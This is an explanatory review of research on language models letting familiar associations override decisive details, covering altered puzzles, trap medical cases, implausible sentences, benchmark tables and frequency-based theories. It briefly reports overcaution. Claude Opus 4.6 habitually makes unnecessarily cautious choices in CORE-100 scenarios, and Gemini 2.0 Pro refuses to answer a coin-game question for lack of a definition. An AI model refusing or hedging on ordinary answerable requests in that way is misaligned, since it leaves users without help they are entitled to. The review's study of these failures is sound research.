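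All 1,145 prompts in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describe a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and include numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, objecting and declining to carry on in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan in 44.0% of cases, much as Claude did in the answers that mentioned the car but still recommended walking. A model that objected to every plan would get a perfect score on this test. The researchers also kept prompts because they had made a model fail, and they say the results don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

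#### Does Real-Life Constrained QA have the same weakness?

Hu and colleagues, who built Scientist QA, also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices, called Real-Life Constrained QA. They started from common word associations and drew the tempting wrong options from them. GPT wrote the scenarios, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In one question, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it.

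| Model | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 182 | 36.4% |

At least one model failed on 211 of the questions. Unlike the car-wash question, these scenarios usually state the decisive fact, so the model doesn't have to think of it. An error therefore shows that a familiar association can outweigh a fact stated in the prompt, unless the model misunderstood the wording, which is often technical.

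The benchmark largely shares the weakness of the others, because none of its questions is paired with a version that lacks the constraint. About 338 of the 500 questions involve an object that has to be present, connected or attached, judging by Hu and colleagues' constraint labels. A model that always recommended bringing the object would presumably get most of these right without considering what the object was for.

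It would not do as well on the rest. In one question, the user is reporting a toll error to a payroll office that only scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. The right choice is to give payroll a copy, and a model that handed over the original got the question wrong by choosing what looks like the safer option. Such questions partly guard against a habit of caution, but they can't measure it without matched pairs. A low error rate like Gemini's is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Gemini would answer if the mechanic only wanted a signature.

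### How reliable are the best models on easy questions?

The models in these studies are no longer the newest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 18 models published in November, is the best available evidence of model performance at the end of 2026. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions.

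The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%. All five reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they can solve these problems but don't do so every time.

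Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time, since $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$. The consistency score is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised on a task.

The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries.

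The exam provides little evidence about rules of thumb overriding decisive details. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only four of the 136 families test common sense and physical reasoning. The variants in a family check whether a model can repeat a success. They don't expose a stable habit, because a model that recommended driving for every errand would pass any number of rewordings of the car-wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a stable habit in the 19 CORE-100 scenarios where it was usually too cautious, making the same unnecessary choice in about 97% of its answers.

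## What happens when a familiar puzzle, premise or medical case is changed?

In the car wash question, a general rule about distance conflicts with one detail. A model can also recall the whole solution to a well-known problem and give it even though the problem has changed. Psychologists call the human version of this mistake the Einstellung effect, in which a solution a person already knows keeps them from looking for the right one.

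The classic demonstration is Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiment, published in 1942. People had to measure out a set amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems of this kind, Luchins gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method gives 42. The answer is just 28 − 3, but many of those who had practised failed to find it, while people without the practice found it easy.

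### Puzzles with one condition changed

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in 11 language models. They took 25 well-known puzzles, which the leading models solve almost perfectly, and wrote 149 variations with different answers.

In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise. That happens in 2 of the 8 combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a variation, all the ants walk clockwise, so the chance is 0. A GPT, a Gemini and a Claude model all answered 3/4 to this version.

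Three people graded the six commercial models' answers. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

When a model recalls the answer to a familiar puzzle, it can also state a false fact to support that answer. In a traditional riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of armed killers and a room full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they must be dead. In a changed version, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions and gave the reason that they would be dead or too weak to hurt him, but a lion can easily go three days without a meal. The model seems to have recalled the answer first and then made up a false fact to support it, much as GPT-4 did when it invented a degree for a senator.

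The scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because some variations have more than one sensible answer. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without wetting its fur, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The graders gave no credit for other plausible explanations, such as a frozen river. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variations as closed questions for a separate test, so the problem may affect more than a quarter of the set.

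The problems in *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) are less open to interpretation. Its Chinese-language benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 short text problems, mostly at primary-school level, each paired with a version that looks almost the same but needs a different method.

In one problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours on a river that flows at 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat covers (15 + 3) × 8 = 144 km and returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B. A drifting boat moves only as fast as the river, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12 hours. It made the same mistake when the question said "floating" instead of "drifting", but it detected the change when the question used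 both words.

Yan and colleagues ran every problem five times and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They also repeated the test, this time telling the model that the problems contained no mistakes and that it should follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 86.1% | 26.3% |
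| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 86.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 20.9% | 44.4% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 79.0% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 35.4% |

Across all 25 model settings, accuracy fell by an average of 52 points from the original problems to the altered ones. Some of the altered problems have no solution, such as finding when two cars will meet if they drive away from each other. A model might fail these because it treats every question as answerable, and o1 got only 13.8% of them right. But there are just 32 of them, and without them o1's score on the altered problems would rise only from 29.9% to about 34%.

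The benchmark also has 57 pairs of image problems, many of them based on famous optical illusions. GPT-4o fell from 87.0% on the originals to 14.7% on the altered versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models often identified the illusion in their answers and the Claude models usually didn't. Recognising the illusion would help a model answer the standard question but mislead it when the question changed.

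### Could the model have taken the change for a typing error?

A person who sees an odd word in a familiar puzzle may assume it is a mistake, and a helpful assistant could reasonably do the same. Suppose ten people send a model the boat problem with the word "drifts", and eight of them meant "sails". A model that solves the original problem gives those eight what they wanted.

The wording of some altered puzzles encourages this reading. In the ant variation, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is odd because the puzzle has already fixed the direction. One model wrote that it took the phrase to mean that each ant picks a direction at random.

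The instruction in Yan and colleagues' test addresses this objection. If models were only correcting what they took for mistakes, their scores on the altered problems should have recovered once the prompt ruled them out. The scores rose by about 5 points on average. Yan and colleagues report a remaining drop of 46.9 points, but they measure it from scores on the original problems without the instruction. When both versions include the instruction, the gap is about 44 points.

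The instruction also made Gemini 2.0 Pro too literal on the original problems, and its score on them fell by almost half. For example, it refused to answer whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define fairness.

Models may also have ignored the instruction, so the test doesn't completely rule out the typing-error explanation, but other checks make it less likely. o1 solved only 49.4% of the altered problems even when the prompt included the instruction and the original problem with its solution, so that it could compare the two versions. It also failed an English version of the car problem, which Yan and colleagues rewrote so that no single typing error could explain the wording. In that version, the car in the eastern city drives east and the car in the western city drives west.

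*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar case, based on Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. In the original puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, and each new pair does the same. If no rabbits die, the number of pairs in successive months is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with each number the sum of the two before it. Jang and colleagues made the starting pair permanently infertile, so there are no births and the number of pairs stays at one.

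A model that answered without reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial, and interpreted "permanently infertile" as "temporarily infertile". Every newborn pair is temporarily infertile in the original puzzle, so this reading restores the familiar sequence. It is hard to justify as correcting a typo, because the two words are opposites and a writer is unlikely to type one for the other by accident. Another altered puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated that statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

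Even when a changed condition is probably a mistake, a model can point out the possible mistake and answer both the question as written and the familiar version. Silently replacing the condition doesn't help a user who meant what they wrote.

### Does reasoning make the problem worse?

Jang and colleagues tested several models on 80 altered puzzles with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
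|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models did much worse when they reasoned. This is surprising, since reasoning reduced known-fact errors about scientists and gave models more chances to recall a relevant fact. The result also differs from those of the other puzzle tests. On Yan and colleagues' altered problems, reasoning made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.8% without it and 25.1% with it) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.4% and 23.8%). In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, the reasoning model o3 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

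The kind of alteration may explain the difference. Jang and colleagues deliberately made their puzzles trivial. In one, someone has to measure 3 gallons of water and already has a 3-gallon jug. Developers train reasoning models largely on hard problems, so a model may take a very easy answer to mean that it has misread the question. The trace about the rabbits fits this explanation. The 80 puzzles are also variations on only ten ideas, so a few famous puzzles could account for much of the drop.

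The same paper has 84 altered problems from mathematics competitions and tests, but errors in the answer key make those results less reliable. One problem asks for every real number $x$, other than 1, for which

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2.$$

The answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Only 3 is correct, and a model that gave that answer alone would be marked wrong. Another problem asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six letters are consecutive numbers in some order. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller. So the key is wrong for at least two of the six mathematics problems printed in the paper.

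These errors matter less when the same model attempts the same problems under two prompts. Qwen3-32B with reasoning on solved 29.6% of the 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students. When Jang and colleagues told the model that the problem had no typos, it solved between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. Some of the mistakes here therefore also seem to occur because the model treats the alteration as a typo, though 34 problems are too few to estimate how many.

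### Riddles without a trick

These puzzle tests used models from 2024 and 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a related problem. It compares genuine riddles with "riddle riddles", which are worded like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. As a made-up example, "What gets wetter the more it dries?" is a genuine riddle (a towel), but "What gets wetter the more it rains?" is a riddle riddle that can be answered with "the ground".

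The models looked for an inventive answer in 82.7% of trials on the genuine riddles, and still did so in 49.7% of trials on the ones without a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on the large majority of these, but each of the other eight models kept looking for a trick more than a third of the time.

Here the models carried over a way of answering, but not necessarily a particular answer like 3/4 for the ants. The percentages therefore aren't comparable with those of the older tests, but they do suggest that familiar wording could still mislead most of the leading models in mid-2026.

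### Unbelievable premises and sentences

In the altered puzzles, a known solution gets in the way. A known fact can do the same when the task is to judge an argument or read a sentence. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, not by whether the conclusion follows. Consider this argument:

- All birds can fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Therefore, penguins can fly.

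The argument "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. But the first premise is false, and someone who remembers that penguins can't fly may wrongly call the argument invalid. Someone who knows that roses are flowers may make the opposite mistake and accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." That argument is invalid, since cats also need water and aren't flowers. In both examples the recalled fact is true and relevant to the topic, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is valid.

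Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the logically correct answer is also believable.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, found a similar effect in reading. They wrote sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Each plausible sentence has an implausible counterpart with the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". The correct answer to "Who seated the waiter?" is the mailman, even though that is odd. The hardest sentences have six nested clauses.

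The easiest questions ask who did what to whom. With reasoning off and a single nested clause, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 99.2% of these correctly for plausible sentences and 95.4% for implausible ones. With six nested clauses, it scored 80.9% and 43.0%. When it could no longer parse the grammar, it evidently relied on what usually happens. Turning reasoning on raised the six-clause scores to 94.6% and 91.9%, which cut the gap from 37.9 points to 2.7.

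Reasoning didn't always prevent the error. In one implausible sentence, a teacher reads a mailman his rights, as a police officer would during an arrest. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that nobody in the sentence did this.

Knowledge of what is likely can also hurt models when a sentence is plausible. On questions about what an action led to, the three models without reasoning averaged 14.8% on the plausible sentences and 20.4% on the implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think the models followed a familiar association to a wrong answer instead of tracing the chain of events.

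But the plausible and implausible sentences differ in more than plausibility. The implausible ones contain phrases such as "trumpeted at" and "echolocated", which may be hard to process in any sentence. The comparison with people is weaker still. Madhusudan and colleagues found that plausibility helped their 24 volunteers at some levels of difficulty and hindered them at others. But each score is based on only 18 answers, from three people answering six questions about one sentence, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

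Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, largely avoided the problem of vocabulary by rearranging the same words, so that the plausible "The bartender blended the cocktail" became the implausible "The cocktail blended the bartender." They asked yes-or-no questions about who did what, and made the task harder by scattering the numbers and signs of simple sums among the words. The model also had to do the sums in one condition but could ignore them in another.

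Doing the sums widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, generally did worse on the implausible sentences when sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them. In a small experiment with people, the gap grew from 2.5 points without sums to 6.4 points with them, but only 14 participants remained after screening, too few for a statistical test.

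The models had understood similar sentences without the sums. Adding the sums apparently made them more likely to replace what the sentence stated with what they knew about bartenders. Relying on plausibility makes some sense when a text is garbled. If half the words are missing, "the bartender blended the cocktail" is the better guess, but here all the words were present.

### Medical cases with one finding changed

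Doctors often recognise a disease from a familiar pattern of symptoms, but a single finding can show that the pattern is misleading. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models account for such a finding. They credit Kim, Podlasek and colleagues with showing the Einstellung effect in clinical questions a year earlier.

The benchmark has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case that differ only in the findings that decide between two diagnoses. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of collapsed lung has sudden chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is that he has another. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking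 an artery in the lungs. A model diagnosed the control case correctly but also diagnosed a collapsed lung in the trap case.

Chen and colleagues measure this with the Bias Trap Rate. It counts only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the control case correctly, and gives the share of these in which the model repeated that diagnosis for the trap case:

$$R = \frac{\text{control correct and same diagnosis repeated for the trap}}{\text{control correct}}$$

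Out of every 1,000 pairs of cases, GPT-5 diagnosed about 543 of the control cases correctly. It repeated the same diagnosis in 282 of the matching trap cases, so its Bias Trap Rate is 282/543, or 52%. It gave the correct new diagnosis in 158 and a different wrong diagnosis in the remaining 103.

The table gives these results for 7 of the 17 systems tested. The last three columns cover only pairs with a correct control diagnosis, and the last two come from dividing Chen and colleagues' published figures.

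| Model | Control correct | Same diagnosis repeated (Bias Trap Rate) | Trap correct | Other wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
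| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |

Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger expectations, which make them overlook contrary evidence. Gemini's results fit this, but GPT-5's don't. GPT-5 has a higher Bias Trap Rate than Claude, yet it diagnosed the trap cases correctly just as often, while Claude's wrong answers more often named a third disease. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of all 15 models tested without an agent framework, but mainly because so many of its other answers were wrong in a different way. A low Bias Trap Rate therefore doesn't mean that a model made good use of the changed finding.

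A model can diagnose the control case correctly without using the deciding finding. Chen and colleagues started from cases in which the source data gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability. A model that diagnoses a collapsed lung in any young smoker with sudden chest pain gets the control right without considering the patient's past illnesses. If it repeats the diagnosis in the trap case, the patient is misdiagnosed, but the model has applied the same rule and has not overridden any knowledge of the deciding finding.

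#### How sound are the trap diagnoses?

A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, especially in a smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs. A doctor would order a scan before deciding. A benchmark that accepts only one diagnosis per case doesn't let a model answer that a scan is needed, and some of the models' "wrong" diagnoses may be reasonable first guesses.

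Four experienced physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them, which suggests that most of the intended diagnoses are at least defensible. But the physicians judged whether the cases and diagnoses made sense rather than diagnosing the cases themselves, so their approval doesn't show how often doctors would repeat the first diagnosis.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also helped screen the trap cases. Each judged whether the case pointed to the intended diagnosis, and a pair needed at least two votes to stay in the set. GPT-5 must therefore have missed some diagnoses it had accepted when screening, unless the other two models supplied nearly all the votes. This resembles a known-fact error, but the evidence is weaker because a model may simply agree with a plausible suggestion.

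#### Did GPT-5 overlook the finding or explain it away?

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's failures into three kinds. In about 35%, which they call blindness, the model never mentioned the deciding finding in its reasoning. In 43% it mentioned the finding but reasoned too little about it and kept the usual diagnosis. In the other 22% it overthought the case and invented a reason why the finding fit the wrong disease.

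The paper's introduction describes the 43% and 22% as shares of the cases in which GPT-5 mentioned the finding. This is probably a mistake, because the three figures add up to 100% and the appendix presents them as categories of the same set of failures. If they are shares of all failures, GPT-5 mentioned the deciding finding in about 65% of the cases it got wrong, and explained it away in a third of those.

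The exact split is uncertain because GPT-5 itself did most of the sorting, which depends on the visible reasoning, and human experts checked only a subset.

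## Why does the wrong association win?

A rule that misleads a model usually appeared far more often in the training data than its exception did. For example, people often write about walking short distances and rarely about having to take a car to the car wash. Many researchers therefore explain these errors by frequency. Others argue that the model registers the exception but doesn't use it when producing an answer. Both explanations can be true, because the first is about the training data and the second is about what happens inside the trained model.

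### How a common fact can suppress a rarer one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how frequency affects which association wins. In knowledge overshadowing, a common fact suppresses a rarer one that shares much of its wording. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. The association between North Korea and Kim evidently outweighed the word "singer". A model can make this mistake even if every sentence in its training data is true, because it joins part of one fact to part of another.

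Suppose the training data contains many sentences saying that a try in rugby union is worth 5 points, and only a few saying that a try in rugby league is worth 4. The sentences share most of their words, and only "union" or "league" tells them apart. If the model answers 5 when asked about league, the common fact has overshadowed the rare one. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the relative hallucination rate:

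$$R = \frac{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare question})}{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common question})}$$

If a model gives the answer "5" on 90% of union questions and 27% of league questions, its rate is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. A rate of 1 would mean that the word "league" made no difference to how often the model answered "5".

Nobody can count every statement of a fact on the web, so Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied the popularity ratio $P$, the number of sentences with the common fact divided by the number with the rare one, from 2 to 100. The rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this ratio:

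$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $P_c = 2$, and logarithms to base 10, a ratio of 20 gives $R = 0.3 \times \log(20/2) = 0.3$. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.09 to $R$, so a ratio of 40 gives $0.3 \times \log(40/2) \approx 0.39$ and a ratio of 80 gives about 0.48.

The formula can't hold for every ratio. It gives a negative rate when $P$ is below $P_c$, and with these values the rate exceeds 1 above a ratio of about 4,300. In real training data, the ratio between a famous fact and an obscure one could easily be larger than 100, the highest ratio in the experiment.

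The law did hold for other models within that range. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict how often models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters would make such errors after further training on invented facts written in ordinary English. The predictions were off by 8% on average, equivalent to predicting 46% or 54% when the true rate is 50%.

The rate also rose as the shared wording got longer relative to the part that distinguishes the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. When they asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in the box, it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, it answered 50%. But the longer description also resembles the original thought experiment more closely, so length may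 not explain the change.

#### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues also found a higher rate in larger models. They attribute this to larger models compressing information more efficiently, which blurs rare facts into common ones. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), a follow-up study, similarly suggests that a larger model generalises the common pattern sooner. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts increases with the logarithm of model size.

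Both findings can be true. A small model might answer 30% of rare questions correctly, give the common answer to 20% and give another wrong answer to 50%. A larger one might get 60% right, give the common answer to 25% and get 15% wrong in other ways. The larger model overshadows more but is still twice as accurate. The experiments also used small artificial datasets and several model families, so they are weak evidence that larger commercial models make more of these errors.

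### Does frequency predict errors about real facts?

For ordinary training data, researchers mostly have to estimate frequency from substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that between 40% and 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. This is weak evidence of a general bias toward popular names, because a wrong answer picked at random might be more popular about half the time.

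The same study counted how often each answer occurs together with the subject of the question. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. A random wrong answer would rarely do so, which makes this better evidence that associations mislead models. But simple co-occurrence can't explain the remaining wrong answers, which were the majority. Of the study's three frequency measures, co-occurrence between the subject and the correct answer was most closely related to accuracy.

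*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives an example of a model producing a famous name instead of a rare one. The prompt described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, but the model answered Elon Musk. As the prompt passed through the model's layers, concepts related to Musk became more prominent and the probability of his name rose. Since the two men share a first name and a profession, this would be a case of overshadowing.

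*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that LLaMA-3-8B's association-driven errors, like its correct answers, were mostly about popular subjects. Both were rare among the subjects with the fewest page views (5% for correct answers and 1% for association-driven errors). This makes sense, because a model has to have learned something about a subject before it can recall the wrong thing about it. A subject's popularity therefore doesn't distinguish these errors from correct recall.

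### A theory of cues and tasks

Hu and colleagues' latent key-task model is a more general theory of how frequency leads to errors. A prompt activates a cue (the "key"), which retrieves a way of handling the question (the "task"). In the car wash question, "50 meters" is a cue for choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" is a cue for working out what the errand requires. Each combination of a key and a task is a path to an answer, and the language model gives more weight to paths that were common in training.

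Let $y_s$ be the answer that the misleading shortcut leads to, and $y^*$ the correct answer. Write $\pi_s$ and $\pi_*$ for the frequencies of the two paths in training, and $r_s$ and $r_*$ for the probability that each path, once taken, produces its own answer. For a prompt $z$, the main theorem then states that

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \cdot \frac{r_s}{r_*} \gtrsim 1.$$

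The odds of the shortcut answer over the correct one depend on how much more common the shortcut path was in training and how much more reliably it produces its answer than the correct path does. If the shortcut was 20 times as common and both paths are equally reliable, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

#### How much do the assumptions supply?

Much of this conclusion comes from the assumptions. Normally, the details of a prompt should change the odds. If the words "wash my car" fit the correct path 50 times better than the shortcut, they should turn odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the shortcut into 20 to 50, and the correct answer should win. But under Assumption 3.1, once the prompt has brought up the two candidate cues, the rest of it doesn't change the odds between them. Another assumption does the same for the odds between tasks.

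Hu and colleagues also define the shortcut as the more frequent path and assume that it is at least as reliable as the correct one, so both ratios are at least 1 by construction. The theorem describes what happens if a model ignores the decisive constraint, but it doesn't explain why the model would ignore it.

The proof also drops a factor that can be important. Suppose the shortcut cue goes with its task in 40% of its appearances in training, and the correct cue goes with its task in 2%. Under the theorem, this gives the shortcut a 20-fold advantage. But the assumptions leave only two possible tasks for each cue, so the two tasks' probabilities must add up to 1. If each cue is 20 times as likely to go with its own task as with the other one, each retrieves its own task about 95% of the time, and the shortcut has no advantage. Hu and colleagues absorb the missing factor into an approximation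 because it is bounded, but here it is 1/20, which cancels the 20-fold advantage. Any difference in how common the cues themselves are would remain.

#### The relaxed version

Hu and colleagues present the two-path theorem as the simplest case and don't claim that context never matters. In an appendix, they allow any number of paths and let the prompt raise or lower the weight of each one by up to a factor of $B$. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of shortcut paths, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of paths that respect the constraint and $\pi_i$ the training frequency of path $i$, then

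$$\frac{P(\mathcal{S} \mid z)}{P(\mathcal{F} \mid z)} \ge \frac{1}{B^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} \pi_i}.$$

With $B = 3$, the prompt can shift the odds by a factor of at most 9. A 20-fold frequency advantage then leaves the shortcuts ahead by at least 20/9, or about 2.2 to 1. With $B = 5$, the lower limit is 20/25, or 0.8, so the correct paths may win.

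This version is more plausible because it allows the decisive constraint to have some influence. It also makes the theory quantitative, since a shortcut is certain to win only if its frequency advantage exceeds $B^2$. But Hu and colleagues couldn't measure $B$ or the training frequencies in the commercial models they tested, and they don't claim that frequency is the only cause of any particular error.

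They do expect a model to avoid the error if it often saw the two cues together in training, because it could then have learned which one matters. Researchers could test this by adding different numbers of texts about car washes to a model's training data and seeing how many it takes before the model recommends driving.

### Did the more famous scientist win?

If models favour whatever was common in training, they should tend to choose the more famous of two scientists. Hu and colleagues tested this on Scientist QA. They scored each scientist's fame by averaging the length, views from 2020 to 2025 and number of external links of the person's Wikipedia page, after putting all three on a common scale. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions.

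All eight model settings made fewer errors on those questions, not more. The table shows three of them.

| Model and setting | Error rate when the wrong scientist is not more famous | Error rate when the wrong scientist is more famous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 34.19% | 17.40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 41.25% | 34.69% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 13.52% | 8.20% |

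Part of the reason may be that models are more likely to recall the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, such as Einstein's Nobel Prize, when that scientist is famous. This could hide a real bias toward famous names. Comparing only questions for which the model answered both probe questions correctly would partly remove this problem.

When models gave the same answer to both probe questions, they chose the more famous scientist in only 45% to 50% of cases. This also makes a hidden preference for fame less likely, because such a preference should have been easiest to see when the models had little else to go on.

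Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading associations are between a person and a particular kind of detail, such as an award or a university, rather than with the person's name in general. This fits the earlier finding that Llama mentioned some details far more often when writing about one scientist than about the other. It also limits how much the theory can explain by how often a name appears. But without counts of how often each person and detail appear together in the training data, the more specific explanation remains untested for these models.

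### Does the model register the constraint but not use it?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that the model registers the constraint in its internal activity, rather than missing it altogether, but still answers as if it weren't there. They call this a routing problem because the information doesn't reach the decision.

Their evidence comes from probing and activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the prompt from these numbers. (These probes are unrelated to the probe questions in Scientist QA.) If the classifier works on new prompts, the hidden states must contain information that distinguishes those prompts. In activation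 patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processes another, then measure how the answer changes. This tests whether the information in the hidden state affects the answer, which probing alone can't show.

Li and colleagues used 100 everyday scenarios like the car-wash one. Each had an original version with an unstated constraint, a version with the constraint removed, and a version that stated it in an extra sentence. They trained the classifier to tell the original prompts from the constraint-removed ones. For patching, they copied the last token's hidden state from the version that stated the constraint into the other two.

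| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers, constraint unstated | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy of written answers, constraint stated | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of the classifier at its best layer | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Effect of patching when the constraint holds | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Effect of patching when the constraint is removed | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

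The last two rows give the difference in log probability between the correct answer and the tempting one, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A shift of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by about 590. Patching had a very large effect in Qwen3-14B and almost none in GPT-OSS-20B, although the two models answered about equally well.

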